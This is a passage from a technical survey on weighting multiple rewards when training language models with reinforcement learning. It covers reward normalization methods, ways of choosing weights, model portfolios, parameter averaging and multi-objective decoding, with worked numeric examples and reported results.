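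SAW gives each reward a weight proportional to its standard deviation divided by its mean, both calculated over the current batch. On the tool-calling benchmark, it raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 32.6% to 33.5% when added to GRPO, and from 33.8% to 34.0% when added to GDPO. It made each training step less than 3% slower, while another method, which compares the gradients of the separate rewards, more than doubled the time per step.

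He and colleagues acknowledge that adding a constant to a reward changes the ratio, and therefore the weight, because it changes the mean but not the standard deviation. The weight changes even though no response has become better or worse relative to another. This is a particular problem for scores from a Bradley-Terry reward model, whose zero point is arbitrary. The GRPO version also leaves the raw rewards in the sum, so a reward on a larger scale still has more influence.

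*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the distance from the maximum score instead. It starts from GDPO and multiplies each weight by $(1-s_k)^\gamma$, where $s_k$ is the average reward as a fraction of its possible range. If format has reached 0.95 and correctness 0.40, then with $\gamma=0.75$ the multipliers are about 0.11 and 0.68, so equal weights become a ratio of more than six to one in favour of correctness. The method needs known upper and lower limits for each reward. It also keeps a high weight on an objective that is stuck well below its maximum, for example because a faulty scorer never gives more than half marks.

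This comparison is useful because it tests several methods in the same setting, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model trained for correctness and brevity. The table shows averages over four mathematics benchmarks and two or three training runs.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| GRPO | 33.2% | 834 |
| GDPO | 42.6% | 487 |
| SAW | 47.4% | 855 |
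| Saturation-aware reweighting | 49.9% | 856 |

GDPO beat GRPO on both accuracy and length. The two adaptive methods were more accurate than GDPO, but their responses were about 75% longer, so part of their advantage comes from a different trade-off between accuracy and length. The 2.5-point gap between the two adaptive methods is not much larger than the variation between runs of the same method.

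*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) does not change the balance between the rewards. Its method keeps the designer's weighted sum and subtracts the group average, as GRPO does, but divides by the square root of the sum of all the entries in the rewards' correlation matrix. Every advantage in a group therefore differs from its GRPO value by the same positive factor, so for any one prompt, the rewards push the model in the same direction as under GRPO and only the size of the push differs. With two uncorrelated rewards whose standard deviations are 1 and 5, GRPO divides by 5.10 and CorrGRPO by 1.41. Doubling all the weights doubles the advantages in CorrGRPO, whereas it leaves them unchanged in GRPO.

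In programming experiments with seven rewards, CorrGRPO raised the average share of problems solved by 0.8 to 4.2 percentage points over GRPO at all four model sizes. The largest model averaged 47.3% with GRPO, 48.9% with GDPO and 51.5% with CorrGRPO. CorrGRPO cannot fix the translation failure described above, because the reward with the larger spread still dominates the sum. But its gains over GRPO suggest that some of the improvement from these methods comes from changing how much each prompt contributes to training rather than from a better balance between objectives.

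### Choosing a normalization

Before training, a developer can sample several responses to each of a representative set of prompts and log every reward separately. The developer can then compute each reward's mean, its standard deviation among responses to the same prompt, and the correlations between rewards, both within prompts and across the batch. Olaleye and colleagues propose collecting these data for a few dozen steps, though they have not tested how well the data predict problems. Multiplying each weight by its reward's standard deviation shows which reward would dominate a raw sum. If a reward's mean is close to its maximum, the model has little left to learn from it. A correlation close to 1 suggests that two rewards are near-duplicates, and it is usually better to merge them.

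The developer then has to decide which quantity the weights are meant to weight:

- **Raw units.** If a point has a fixed meaning, such as a dollar or a passed test, the program should add the rewards before normalizing, as GRPO and CorrGRPO do. Standardizing each reward on each prompt would change the exchange rates.
- **Typical differences.** If the scales are arbitrary, the developer can divide each reward by a standard deviation measured once on a reference set. For standard deviations of 0.5 and 5, equal influence requires multipliers of 2 and 0.2. These stay the same for every prompt, so the objective remains a single weighted sum.
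- **Relative performance on each prompt.** GDPO suits a developer who wants each reward to have a similar say wherever the responses differ. It is safest with pass-or-fail rewards. For continuous rewards, a minimum value for the standard deviation would prevent tiny differences from receiving huge weights.
- **Distinct information.** If the weights should apply only to what each reward adds to the others, whitening is an option, but the developer needs to check the resulting weights for negative signs.

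In adaptive methods such as SAW, the weights also depend on how far training has progressed. Even with fixed weights, the developer should keep logging the rewards, since a reward's standard deviation can fall from 0.5 at the start to 0.05 once the model has learned the objective.

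## Choosing the weights

Once the rewards are on meaningful scales, someone still has to choose their weights. The methods for doing this differ in how many models the developer has to train and whose judgement decides the result.

### Sweeping a grid

The simplest method is a grid search. The developer trains one model for each of many weight vectors, measures every objective separately, and lets a person or a held-out evaluation pick the winner. If the weights add up to 1 and change in steps of $1/m$, the number of weight vectors for $d$ objectives is

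$$\binom{m+d-1}{d-1}.$$

A grid of non-negative weights that sum to 1, in steps of 0.1, contains 11 vectors for two objectives, 66 for three, 286 for four and 1,001 for five. Halving the step to 0.05 raises the count for five objectives to 10,626.

*Exploration Through Introspection* (2026) ran a search of this kind with simulated agents. It tried seven values for each of four weights, which gives 2,401 combinations. Varying other settings, such as the learning rate, and removing duplicates brought the total to 312,130 reward functions in each of two environments, with 300 runs for each function. A search this large would be infeasible if every combination needed its own language-model training run. Hayes and colleagues add that research papers rarely report the computation used to test discarded weights, so tuning by hand appears to take less computation than it does.

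Models trained with different weights need to be compared by an outside standard, such as success on real tasks or people's choices between the finished models. Comparing their weighted totals doesn't work, because each model tends to score highest under its own weights.

Trying a grid of weights shows what each set produces, which is hard to guess. Hayes and colleagues point out that doubling the reward for a power station's output need not double the output. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* reports that 3:1:1 weights completely failed to steer a Llama model and only partly steered a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Tripling the weight on ease of understanding raised that score by 0.023, but also raised the score for meaning by 0.022 and lowered the score for syntax by 0.079.

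Some developers try to reduce the number of training runs by asking a language model for the weights. In *MLREF* (2026), a language model selects reward modules and proposes a weight for each. Its proposals were inconsistent between rounds, so the method combines them with the measured correlation between each module's reward and task success.

*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) tried fitting weights to recorded driving in a racing game. The researchers took reward functions that had produced poor drivers and adjusted the weights until the totals closely followed those of a reward function that had produced a good driver. Nearly every reward function could be made to correlate almost perfectly with the good one on the recordings, but retraining with the new weights did not always produce a good driver. This may be because a new driver gets into situations that the recordings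 don't cover.

### Fitting weights to people's answers

A developer can also ask users what trade-offs they would accept. A user who would give up at most two points of brevity for one point of helpfulness values helpfulness twice as much per point, which gives weights of 2/3 for helpfulness and 1/3 for brevity. But few people know what a one-point difference looks like in practice. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness, gets a model trained with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and finds that it doesn't behave as intended.

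Choosing between two concrete responses is easier. If their reward vectors are $\mathbf{r}_1$ and $\mathbf{r}_2$, the usual model of the choice is

$$P(\text{first preferred})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\boldsymbol{\theta}\cdot(\mathbf{r}_1-\mathbf{r}_2)}}.$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model with a weighted sum as the score. Dividing the entries of $\boldsymbol{\theta}$ by their total gives the weights, and the size of $\boldsymbol{\theta}$ reflects how consistently the person chooses.

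Suppose a person sees ten pairs in which the first response is 2 points better on helpfulness and 1 point worse on brevity, and picks the first response eight times. In ten other pairs, the first response is 1 point better on helpfulness and 2 points worse on brevity, and the person picks it three times. With two unknowns and two kinds of pair, the best fit reproduces both frequencies exactly:

$$2\theta_h-\theta_b=\log\frac{0.8}{0.2}\approx1.39,\qquad \theta_h-2\theta_b=\log\frac{0.3}{0.7}\approx-0.85.$$

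The solution is $\theta_h\approx1.21$ and $\theta_b\approx1.03$, so the weights are 0.54 and 0.46. Twenty answers are too few to estimate the weights precisely. The standard approximate 95% interval for the helpfulness weight runs from 0.39 to 0.69.

If a person's choices are perfectly consistent, they only put bounds on the weights. If the person had always picked the first response in the first kind of pair and the second response in the other, we would know only that the helpfulness weight lies between 1/3 and 2/3. A good next question would have the person choose between one extra point of helpfulness and one extra point of brevity, because either answer halves that range. Hayes and colleagues describe interactive Thompson sampling, an algorithm that automates this process. It uses Bayesian logistic regression to track which weights are still plausible, and it chooses what to ask based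 on the remaining uncertainty.

Inverse reinforcement learning can use a person's behaviour instead of their answers. It searches for rewards under which the observed behaviour would be the best choice. For example, if a house owner always chooses thermostat policy B from the earlier table, this implies a comfort weight between about 0.29 and 0.46, assuming the owner knows the alternatives and chooses well.

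Kim and colleagues describe two language-model projects from 2025, one by Shenfeld and colleagues and one by Bose and colleagues. Both learn a few basic reward models from many people's data, then estimate each user's weights from that user's comparisons. Such methods need data from every user, and those data can be noisy or go out of date. If each user gets a separately trained model, the computation needed for training also grows with the number of users.

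Other methods learn the objectives as well as the trade-off. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) asks a person which of two behaviours is better under a stated weight vector, and uses the answers to train a reward for each objective. The person has to judge by weights that may not be their own. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) leaves out the weights and studies what can be learned about unknown objectives from comparisons alone.

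### Testing only informative weights

A grid search wastes much of its training when many neighbouring weights select the same policy. A convex coverage set is a set of policies that contains a best one for every weight vector, and a small set is often enough. In the thermostat example, policies A, B and C form such a set. The optimistic linear support algorithm builds a convex coverage set by training only at weights where it might find a new policy to add.

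With two objectives, let $w$ be the weight on the first. The algorithm starts at the extremes, $w=1$ and $w=0$, and finds policies worth (10, 0) and (0, 10). Their scores, $10w$ and $10(1-w)$, cross at $w=1/2$, where both are 5, so the algorithm trains there next. Suppose it finds (7, 6), which scores $6+w$. The new crossings are at

$$10w=6+w \;\Rightarrow\; w=\tfrac{2}{3},\qquad 10(1-w)=6+w \;\Rightarrow\; w=\tfrac{4}{11}.$$

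Crossings, also called corner weights, are the only weights worth testing. Between two neighbouring crossings, the best score found so far is linear in $w$ and the true best score is convex, so the gap between the two scores is largest at one of the crossings.

Convexity also limits the size of the gap. The best scores at $w=1/2$ and $w=1$ are 6.5 and 10, and the true curve can't rise above the straight line between those two points. At $w=2/3$, that line is at 7.67, while the best known policy scores 6.67, so a new policy could gain at most 1.00. The possible gain at $w=4/11$ is larger, at 1.09, so the algorithm tries that weight first.

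Suppose the algorithm finds nothing better at a weight of 4/11, which rules out any gain for weights below 1/2. It then trains at 2/3 and finds (9, 3), which creates two new crossings.

| Crossing | Best known score | Highest possible score | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/11 | 6.36 | 7.45 | 1.09 |
| 2/3, before finding (9, 3) | 6.67 | 7.67 | 1.00 |
| 0.60, after finding (9, 3) | 6.60 | 6.80 | 0.20 |
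| 0.75, after finding (9, 3) | 7.50 | 7.75 | 0.25 |

The algorithm stops when no untested crossing offers a possible gain above a threshold $\tau$. With $\tau=0.3$, it stops here after five training runs, and for every $w$ the set contains a policy that scores within 0.25 of the best. With $\tau=0$, it continues until it has a full convex coverage set. The developer doesn't have to state any weights, but someone still has to choose a policy from the finished set. The set also leaves out any policy that is not optimal for any $w$.

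These guarantees assume that each training run finds the best policy for its weights. *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mossalam, Assael and colleagues, 2016) combined the algorithm with neural networks, and training those may not find the best policy. If a run falls short, the calculated upper limits are too low and the search can stop early, so Mossalam and colleagues used the limits only to decide which weights to try next.

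They also saved training time by starting each run from the network trained at the nearest earlier reward weights. They tested this on a version of Deep Sea Treasure with treasure values changed so that a weighted sum could select any of the ten routes. Copying the network but resetting its last layer worked better than starting from scratch. Copying the whole network sometimes increased the error when the copied policy was already the best one for the new reward weights.

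The algorithm can use an existing single-objective method for each run, provided that the method reports a value for every objective. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) gives this as the reason for choosing the algorithm.

The computation required can still grow quickly with more objectives. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer* (2022) uses a convex coverage set to handle new tasks whose rewards are weighted sums of known features. Zhao, Che and colleagues (2026) write in *Population-Free Pareto Tracking for Sample-Efficient Multi-Policy MORL* that the worst-case computation for this method is exponential in the number of objectives. Their own method trains one policy per objective, then moves along the Pareto front from each one in small updates. They report that its running time grows linearly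 with the number of objectives.

### A small portfolio of models

A KL penalty creates a further problem, because each weight vector can then have its own best policy, and no finite set contains them all. Kim and colleagues settle for a portfolio of models in which some model is nearly the best for every weight vector. If $J_\mathbf{w}(\pi)$ is the weighted reward of policy $\pi$ minus any penalty, and $\text{opt}(\mathbf{w})$ is its highest achievable value, the portfolio must contain, for every $\mathbf{w}$, a policy with

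$$J_\mathbf{w}(\pi)\ge(1-\varepsilon)\,\text{opt}(\mathbf{w})-\delta.$$

Their algorithm, PALM, has three stages:

1. It lays out a grid whose points are close together for small weights. On an even grid with steps of 0.1, the nearest point to a weight of 0.05 can be 0.1, which is twice as large.
2. It trains a model at a grid point only if it can't show that an existing model is good enough there. One of its tests uses the same convexity argument as optimistic linear support.
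3. It removes models that the rest of the portfolio makes redundant.

For $d$ objectives and tolerances $\mu$ and $\alpha$, Kim and colleagues prove that

$$\varepsilon\le2\mu,\qquad \delta\le3d\alpha R_{\max}+2\mu f_{\max},\qquad \text{size}\le d\Big(2+\frac{6}{\mu}\log\frac{1}{\alpha}\Big)^{d-1},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest total of the absolute expected rewards and $f_{\max}$ is the largest penalty. The limit on size is very loose. With two objectives, $\mu=0.1$ and $\alpha=0.01$, it allows 556 models, and with three objectives it allows more than 230,000.

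In the experiments, six models or fewer were enough. The table shows the largest portfolio for each task. "Worst loss" is the largest percentage by which the portfolio falls short of a policy made for the exact weights, measured over a separate set of test weights.

| Task and number of objectives | Grid points | Policies made | Portfolio size | Worst loss: PALM | Evenly spaced weights | Random weights |
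|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (2) | 13 | 6–13 | 3 | 2.3% | 4.5% | 6.4% |
| Safety (2) | 25 | 8 | 4 | 0.04% | 1.0% | 53.2% |
| Assistant (3) | 61 | 14 | 6 | under 0.01% | 1.0% | 26.3% |
| HelpSteer (4) | 14,911 | 11–12 | 5 | 6.8% | 14.6% | 41.3% |

The comparison favours PALM in one respect, because PALM made 11 or 12 models for HelpSteer and kept five, while the other methods made only five. This is fair if serving or reviewing the models takes the most resources, but less fair if training them does. Kim and colleagues also tried an even grid with the same search and pruning and a similar amount of training, and it generally did worse than PALM's grid. For the safety and assistant tasks, they blended the token predictions of models trained on one objective each instead of training a new model for each weight vector.

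Evenly spaced weights can waste a place in the portfolio by producing similar answers. For example, when asked whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun, the system gave nearly the same answer with weights of (0.5, 0.5) as with (0, 1). PALM instead chose weights of about (0.70, 0.30), which gave an answer different from those at (1, 0) and (0, 1).

A portfolio lets users choose by looking at actual behaviour. However, its guarantee of a near-best result covers only people whose preferences can be expressed as a weighted sum of the chosen rewards, and "best" here means the best the training method can reach.

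### Changing the weights during training

Other methods change the weights during training. Some correct for differences in scale or saturation, and others raise a weight when the model breaks a set limit. The three methods below have other targets, none of which is the same as what a user wants.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, propose one method for developers who have already chosen weights. After each step, it measures how much the new model adds to the hypervolume of the best results so far, $\Delta HV$, and multiplies the next step's weighted rewards by

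$$0.5+1.5\tanh(\Delta HV).$$

The factor is 0.5 if the model adds nothing, and approaches 2 for a large improvement. Every response in a step gets the same factor, so the ratio between the weights never changes, and the method works more like a variable learning rate that encourages progress on the front. In standard GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation would cancel the factor. The reported results show clear gains over fixed weights in some settings and losses on one or two objectives in others.

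Their second method does change the ratio, and needs no stated preferences. It calculates a separate gradient, $\mathbf{g}_i$, for each objective and then updates the weights by

$$w_i\;\propto\; w_i\exp\Big(\frac{\eta}{\mu}\,\mathbf{g}_i\cdot\sum_k\mathbf{g}_k\Big),$$

where $\eta$ and $\mu$ control the size of the change. An objective gains weight if its own gradient is large or if improving it also helps the others. Take gradients of (2, 0) for accuracy, (1, 1) for clarity and (0, −0.5) for conciseness. Their sum is (3, 0.5), so the inner products are 6, 3.5 and −0.25. With $\eta/\mu=0.1$, equal weights become 0.43, 0.34 and 0.23. The scale of the rewards matters here, since doubling a reward doubles its gradient.

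Lu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics problems with three rewards, each either 0 or 1. The weight on conciseness soon fell to about 0.2, and most of the weight it lost went to accuracy. The table compares the method to equal fixed weights under GRPO and two other reinforcement learning algorithms. Each entry is an average over the non-dominated versions of the model saved during training.

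| Algorithm | Equal weights: accuracy, tokens, clarity | Changing weights: accuracy, tokens, clarity |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 83.0%, 861, 0.960 | 83.6%, 650, 0.980 |
| REINFORCE | 76.0%, 1,336, 0.850 | 80.2%, 1,202, 0.868 |
| RLOO | 82.0%, 847, 0.937 | 82.0%, 701, 0.980 |

The gains were limited for two other models, in which shorter responses consistently meant lower accuracy. This fits how the method works, since it directs effort to objectives that the model can still improve. That helps when the objectives are compatible, but when they conflict, someone has to decide which to prioritize, and the gradients contain no information about that.

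Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Aligner*, use a small network that reads each prompt and proposes weights. The language model takes these weights as an input and writes a response, and separate reward models score it. The method keeps the best 70% of responses and trains the language model to imitate them. It then adjusts the small network in two ways. One makes the kept responses more probable under the proposed weights, and so favours weights that the language model can already follow. The other pulls the proposals towards a reference that comes from the scores:

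$$\tilde w_k=\frac{e^{r_k/\tau}}{\sum_l e^{r_l/\tau}}.$$

Here $\tau$ is a temperature, not the stopping threshold above. With the paper's setting of 0.5, a response that scores 2 for helpfulness, 1 for harmlessness and 0 for humour gives reference weights of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The largest weight therefore goes to the reward on which the response scores highest. The weights also depend on the arbitrary zero point of each reward model, since adding 1 to every humour score would raise the humour weight.

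Xu and colleagues tested the method on summaries and assistant conversations, with models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. For most pairs of objectives, its trade-off curves matched or beat those of earlier methods. But taking the training weights directly from the reward scores gave worse results than using random weights. This suggests that the scores alone are a poor source of weights, and that the benefit comes from the adjustment to the language model.

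### Whose weights

Hayes and colleagues object to engineers deciding trade-offs for others. They also note that many people may find it unacceptable to combine ethical and economic considerations into a single total. Asking users doesn't fully solve the problem, because users disagree.

Suppose the policies are again (10, 0), (0, 10) and (7, 6). Nine users put a weight of 0.9 on the first objective, and a tenth user puts 0.1. The average weight is 0.82, which selects (10, 0). The nine users each get a score of 9, their highest possible, while the tenth gets 1 and would have had 9 with (0, 10). With (7, 6), the nine would each get 6.9 and the tenth 6.1.

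A policy's score under the users' average weights equals the average of their individual weighted scores for it, so the policy that scores highest under those weights also gives the highest average satisfaction, 8.2 against 6.82 for the compromise. But this holds only if a point is worth the same to every user, and the average doesn't show how satisfaction is distributed among them.

Developers can make the same choice without noticing. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* warns that a single reward learned from everybody's comparisons can favor the majority's preferences and ignore the minority's. It also cites a 2024 result that a reward learned with the Bradley-Terry model can even contradict a preference that all the annotators share.

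One argument for averaged weights is that they are at least explicit. Anyone can read a published weight of 0.82, object to it and calculate who would gain from a different number. A reward model trained on pooled judgements also contains a balance, but that balance depends on who supplied the data and how much they supplied, and nobody can determine it by reading the model's parameters.

This is a good argument for publishing the weights, but an outsider can learn little from them without also knowing the spread of each reward, the strength of any KL penalty and the results on each objective. Publishing them also doesn't help the tenth user unless that user has some say in the decision.

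Keeping people's preferences separate for longer makes the disagreement visible. *LEMUR* (2026) learns a reward model for each teacher, meaning each person or group that supplies comparisons. One set of weights, $\boldsymbol{\omega}_j$, describes how teacher $j$ trades off the objectives, and a second set, $v_j$, says how much each teacher counts. If both levels are linear, the total is

$$\sum_j v_j(\boldsymbol{\omega}_j\cdot\mathbf{r})=\Big(\sum_j v_j\boldsymbol{\omega}_j\Big)\cdot\mathbf{r},$$

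so for any fixed $v_j$ the result is again a single averaged weight vector. The difference is that the developer can see each teacher's score before settling on a policy, and can train several policies with different $v_j$. In the example, a developer who can serve two models could give (10, 0) to the nine users and (0, 10) to the tenth, and everyone would get a score of 9.

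## Covering many trade-offs without retraining

A small portfolio of models can be nearly optimal for every weight vector, but the developer has to search through many vectors to build it. Three other methods need at most one training run per objective and then work with any weights a user chooses. The developer can average the parameters of models trained on separate rewards, combine those models' predictions while they generate text, or train one model that takes the weights as part of its input.

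### Averaging the parameters

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, proposed parameter interpolation for models trained with reinforcement learning. The procedure has three steps:

1. The developer takes one pretrained model and trains a separate copy of it on each reward. With $d$ rewards, this gives $d$ sets of parameters, $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_d$.
2. A program averages them, using coefficients $\lambda_i$ that are not negative and add up to 1:

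$$\theta(\lambda)=\sum_{i=1}^d\lambda_i\theta_i.$$

3. The developer sets the coefficients equal to the user's reward weights, or tries several sets of coefficients on held-out prompts and keeps the one with the highest weighted reward.

The last two steps involve no training, and the averaged model is as small and fast as each of the originals.

Averaging two unrelated neural networks usually produces a useless one. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*. In an attention layer, a standard part of a language model, two matrices affect the output only through their product, so reversing the sign of every entry in both leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. But averaging the reversed network with the original makes both matrices zero.

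Networks trained from separate random starts differ in many arbitrary ways like this. Copies of one pretrained model mostly don't, because further training moves their parameters only a short distance. Over a short distance, the output $f$ of a network is roughly a linear function of its parameters, so

$$f\Big(\sum_i\lambda_i\theta_i\Big)\approx\sum_i\lambda_i f(\theta_i).$$

Averaging the parameters is then nearly the same as running every model and averaging the outputs. When Rame and colleagues averaged the outputs directly in an image-captioning experiment, the scores were better, but running two networks doubled the computation.

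The procedure relies on two assumptions. One is linear mode connectivity, which means that for every reward $R_k$,

$$R_k\Big(\sum_i\lambda_i\theta_i\Big)\ge\sum_i\lambda_i R_k(\theta_i).$$

The right side is the average reward from choosing one of the models at random for each response, with probabilities $\lambda_i$, as in the coin toss between policies A and C. The assumption is therefore that an averaged model does at least as well as this random choice. The other, stronger assumption is that the averaged models cover the whole Pareto front that the training procedure can reach. Rame and colleagues prove that both hold approximately if the rewards are quadratic functions of the parameters and curve along the same axes, but the evidence for real networks is experimental.

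The main experiments used a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained to summarize text, with two reward models for each dataset. They compared the averaged models with models trained on the weighted reward at many weights, using the area between each front and an ideal point, so smaller is better. For news, the areas were 0.367 for averaging and 0.340 for weighted training. For Reddit posts, they were 1.176 and 1.186, and in an image-captioning test both were 0.140. Averaging needed only two training runs for each front.

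In a test with an image generator and two models of aesthetic taste, moving 10% or 20% of the way from one trained generator to the other improved the scores on both rewards. With a simulated walking robot, averaging a fast policy and a cautious one gave a good range of compromises, but a policy trained on an equally weighted sum of the rewards was slightly better.

### Where averaging falls short

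A worked example from Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, shows how averaging can miss the best compromise. Imagine a model with just two parameters, $x$ and $y$, and the rewards

$$r_1=-(x-1)^2-(y-1)^2,\qquad r_2=-(x-3)^2-4(y+1)^2.$$

The best model for $r_1$ is (1, 1), and the best for $r_2$ is (3, −1). With equal weights, averaging the two models gives (2, 0). But $r_2$ falls four times as steeply as $r_1$ when $y$ moves away from its best value, so the best compromise should have $y$ closer to −1. Setting the slope of the weighted reward in $y$ to zero gives $(y-1)+4(y+1)=0$, so $y=-0.6$.

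| Method | Resulting model | Weighted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging with coefficients 0.5 and 0.5 | (2, 0) | −3.500 |
| Averaging with the best coefficients, 0.29 and 0.71 | (2.43, −0.43) | −2.857 |
| Bone Soup | (2, −0.58) | −2.601 |
| Training on the weighted reward | (2, −0.6) | −2.600 |

Testing several coefficients recovers most of the loss, which is a good reason not to copy the user's weights without checking. No coefficients recover all of it, because the best model is not on the line between the other two. This is true even though both rewards are quadratic and curve along the same axes, so the theory's "approximately" can allow a noticeable gap. Shi and colleagues prove that under a KL penalty, too, there are networks and rewards for which no average of the single-reward models is optimal.

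Bone Soup, the method of Xie and colleagues, trains each model on a mixture of rewards before averaging the models. Model $i$'s main objective gets a weight of $b$, and the other objectives share the remaining $1-b$ equally. In the example, $b$ is 0.6, so the two models train with reward weights of (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). Even before averaging, these models are closer to the compromises that most users want than models trained on a single reward would be.

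To serve a user with weights $\mathbf{w}$, Bone Soup solves $B\lambda=\mathbf{w}$ for the coefficients $\lambda$, where the columns of $B$ are the training mixtures. Weights of (0.5, 0.5) give coefficients of 0.5 and 0.5. A user who cares only about the first objective gets coefficients of 3 and −2, which extrapolate far beyond both trained models. In the example, this produces the model (1.00, 0.06), which scores −0.87 on $r_1$, whereas the original method keeps the model (1, 1), which scores 0. Bone Soup therefore does better in the middle of the front but can do worse at the ends. A larger $b$ reduces the extrapolation.

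Xie and colleagues tested the method on two assistant tasks and one summarization task with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. They chose $b$ from 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 after trial runs with a fifth of the usual training steps. Compared with plain averaging, Bone Soup raised the hypervolume from 1.06 to 1.24 for helpfulness and harmlessness, from 1.12 to 1.24 for helpfulness and humor, and from 0.61 to 1.12 for two measures of summary quality. Mixing the rewards may not account for the whole gain, because the method also moves each averaged model 10% to 50% further from its starting point.

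On a question-answering task with three objectives, Bone Soup's front dominated the front from training directly on the weighted rewards. In theory, direct training finds the best policy for its weights, so this result suggests that the direct runs did not reach their optimum.

### Combining predictions while generating text

Averaging parameters gives roughly the same result as averaging the models' outputs, and the outputs can also be combined directly. With a KL penalty, the earlier product formula gives the right combination. When the weights add up to 1, the powers of the reference model in that formula cancel, which leaves

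$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\prod_i\pi_i(y\mid x)^{w_i}.$$

Shi and colleagues used this result to build a method called multi-objective decoding. It does not need the reward models, because the trained policies already contain the information about the rewards.

Every model must be trained with the same reference model and the same $\beta$. If a developer trained the helpfulness model with half the $\beta$ of the safety model, helpfulness would count for twice as much as the user requested, because each model's policy depends on its reward divided by $\beta$.

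The following example has three possible responses, which the reference model produces equally often. $\beta$ is 1 and the weights are equal.

| Response | Rewards | Model for first reward | Model for second reward | Average of probabilities | Normalized product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | (2, 0) | 0.63 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Y | (0, 2) | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Z | (1.2, 1.2) | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.38 |

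Z has the highest weighted reward, 1.2 compared with 1 for the others, and multiplying the models' probabilities makes it the most likely response. Averaging the probabilities makes it the least likely, because each model gives it a probability of only 28%. The product lowers the probability of any response that is unlikely under either model, so it favors responses that are fairly likely under both. The product's mean reward on each objective is 1.08, compared with 1.06 for averaging. The product also stays closer to the reference model.

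The formula applies to whole responses, but language models generate one token at a time, and there are too many possible responses to calculate the constant. Multi-objective decoding therefore applies the product to the next-token probabilities, which means taking a weighted average of their logarithms. Rescaling at each token gives different probabilities from rescaling once for the whole response.

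Suppose a response has two tokens, and both models choose P or Q for the first with equal probability. After P, one model continues with "a" 90% of the time and "b" 10% of the time, while the other does the reverse. After Q, both models always continue with "c". The token-by-token rule picks P half the time because it doesn't account for the models' disagreement about the next token. Under the formula for whole responses, the two responses starting with P have a combined score of $2\times0.5\times\sqrt{0.9\times0.1}=0.3$ and the one starting with Q has a score of 0.5, so P should come first only 37.5% of the time.

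Shi and colleagues also pick the highest-scoring token at each step instead of sampling. This can miss the response with the highest combined score overall, which is the one their theorem concerns. They acknowledge that working token by token may reduce performance.

The derivation also assumes that each model is the optimal policy for its reward. Shi and colleagues prove a limit on the loss when the models aren't optimal. A simple version follows from the earlier result that a policy's shortfall equals $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the optimum. If each model's log-probabilities are within $L$ of its optimal policy's for every response, the combined policy's are within $2L$ of the optimum's, so the loss is at most $2\beta L$. But errors add up over a response, so an error of 0.01 per token could reach 5 over 500 tokens. With $\beta=0.1$, the limit on the loss would be one point of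 reward.

With Llama 2 models trained for helpfulness, harmlessness and humor, combining the predictions with equal weights gave a 12.8% higher overall reward than averaging the parameters. Training on the weighted reward was still better for balancing harmlessness and humor. Xie and colleagues found a much smaller advantage over averaging. Multi-objective decoding had hypervolumes of 1.08, 1.09 and 0.62 in their experiments, compared with 1.06, 1.12 and 0.61 for averaging. The linear approximation predicts that the two methods will give similar results when the models' parameters have stayed close together.

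Combining predictions also works for models whose parameters can't be averaged, as long as they divide text into the same tokens. Shi and colleagues combined a 7-billion-parameter model for coding with two 13-billion-parameter models, one trained for safety and one for general quality. The table shows benchmark scores, where lower is better for toxicity.

| Model or weights (coding, safety, quality) | Coding | Mathematics | Reasoning | Toxicity |
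|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model | 41.7 | 33.0 | 49.1 | 5.0 |
| Safety model | 26.2 | 45.5 | 48.3 | 0.0 |
| Quality model | 27.4 | 49.5 | 49.4 | 1.1 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.34 | 22.0 | 48.5 | 55.7 | 0.01 |
| 0.75, 0.10, 0.15 | 45.1 | 44.0 | 53.0 | 0.58 |

Both combinations did better on reasoning than any of the three models, and the combination with a weight of 0.75 on the coding model was also the best at coding. The combination with nearly equal weights, however, scored lower on coding than any of the three models. Models of different sizes can't have the same reference model, so the derivation doesn't cover this experiment, and a developer has to find good weights by testing.

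The main drawback is the computation needed for every response. With three objectives, three models have to be held in memory and process every token. Shi and colleagues reduce the memory needed by using low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters added to one shared model.

Controlled decoding, a related approach, uses estimates of future reward to guide the choice of text. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) adapts it for cases where nobody has supplied weights. The method estimates the worst-case weights for each block of text, then selects text to score well under them. Generation took less than 4.5% longer than with other controlled decoding methods. In a test with up to ten objectives, the method consistently beat equal weights on the lowest-scoring objective, but both did worse as the number of objectives grew.

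### The same idea for image generators

A diffusion model creates an image by starting from random noise and removing some of it at each step. At every step, it draws the next version of the image from a normal distribution. Zhang, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, combine several such models with the same product rule. A product of powers of normal distributions is another normal distribution once it is rescaled, so the combination has a simple formula:

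$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}=\sum_i\frac{w_i}{\sigma_i^2},\qquad \mu=\sigma^2\sum_i\frac{w_i\mu_i}{\sigma_i^2}.$$

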